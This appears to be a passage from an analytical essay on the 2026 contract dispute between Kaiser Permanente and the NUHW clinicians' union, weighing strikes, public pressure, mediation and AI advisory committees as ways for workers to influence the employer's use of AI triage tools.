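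MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* presents the agreement as a model for other employers. It would be more persuasive with an example of a system Kaiser changed or abandoned because workers objected. The task force's goals include the "accelerated" introduction of AI, which is an awkward aim for a body that may need to recommend waiting. If Kaiser ignores a recommendation, the agreement's AI article gives the unions no obvious remedy.

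The committee approach doesn't really replace strikes, either. Kaiser and its unions created their partnership in 1997 after competitive pressure and labor unrest, including several strikes. Kochan and colleagues also write that workers need both leverage and formal structures to get employers to compromise. Kaiser may listen to the Alliance partly because its members have shown they will strike.

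### The case for strikes and public pressure

Kaiser had told NUHW that it needed flexibility and had asked for more freedom over layoffs and outside referrals. Advice from a committee wouldn't have prevented Kaiser from using that freedom. NUHW held out for limits in the contract itself, and by its own account it defeated the demands it considered most dangerous.

Before the strike, few patients would have known that a questionnaire might determine which kind of therapy they were offered. By the end of the summer, the state was investigating the triage system, and public pressure had also made Kaiser publicly deny that AI diagnoses patients or makes clinical decisions. NUHW can use those denials in future disputes even if the contract's wording turns out to be weak.

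This approach was expensive for the clinicians. They worked for more than 13 months after their old contract expired, and Kaiser said its raises would not be backdated. For a therapist earning $120,000 a year, for example, a 5 percent raise is worth $500 a month, so waiting from the start of July to the middle of November would have cost about $2,250, not counting the October raise. The cost could be lower if the final contract included back pay or a bonus. Kaiser blamed part of the delay on NUHW, which it said had refused to begin mediation before August.

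Much of what NUHW says it won was also defensive. Its clinicians struck, waited and campaigned largely to stop Kaiser from weakening their contract. That may have been worth doing, but it is different from gaining a say in the next system Kaiser buys. The Alliance has a formal way to discuss new systems, but it isn't clear that NUHW does.

A union could combine the two approaches, using a strike to win a firm limit on layoffs and using a committee to deal with individual tools. NUHW's rejection of Kaiser's committee makes sense if Kaiser offered it in place of firm limits, but it would be harder to justify if NUHW could have had both.

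### Whether the sympathy strike helped NUHW

The strike doesn't seem to have changed Kaiser's position quickly. Kaiser was offering raises of 17.5 percent on February 27, before the strike, and the same on July 1. In early April, two weeks after the strike, it wrote that restrictive wording on technology would not be prudent. Its one visible change on AI was to propose an advisory committee in June, and the Alliance agreement may have prompted that more than the strike did. On July 1, Kaiser described the talks as at a standstill.

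Several other things happened before the settlement in November:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20 | NUHW filed its complaint about the triage system with state and federal regulators |
| July 21 | San Francisco's supervisors held their hearing |
| August | Mediation was due to begin |
| August 31 | The nurses' contract expired |
| By September 3 | San Francisco adopted its resolution on Kaiser's use of AI |
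| November | NUHW's members ratified their contract |

Mediation is probably the best single explanation for the timing. In Southern California in 2025, talks dragged on through months of striking. They picked up in the last two weeks, after eight workers had held a five-day hunger strike. Mark Ghaly, a former state health secretary, and Darrell Steinberg, a former mayor of Sacramento, were mediating during those two weeks. Mediators can help two sides find acceptable terms, but the sides usually need some pressure to look for them. Some of that pressure may have come from the regulators' attention and from complaints by San Francisco, a large customer.

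The best argument that the nurses helped is that Kaiser feared a longer strike by both the nurses and the clinicians. A hospital can postpone therapy appointments for a day more easily than it can run its wards without nurses, and in March CNA showed that it was willing to call out a much larger workforce for the clinicians' sake. From September 1 until NUHW settled, neither group appears to have had a no-strike clause in force, and the nurses could have struck over demands of their own. Settling with the clinicians removed part of that risk.

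The dates fit that argument, but they also fit an ordinary settlement in mediation. There is no evidence that CNA threatened a second strike for NUHW, and by the autumn the nurses' own contract would have worried Kaiser even without the March strike. The sympathy strike probably helped somewhat, mostly by drawing attention to the dispute and making a larger strike more believable, but it is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

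Kaiser's proposals from August to November would help explain why it dropped its layoff and AI demands. If it dropped them early in mediation, before the nurses' contract expired, the complaint and the publicity would look more important. If it kept them until September or October, fear of a joint strike would be a better explanation.
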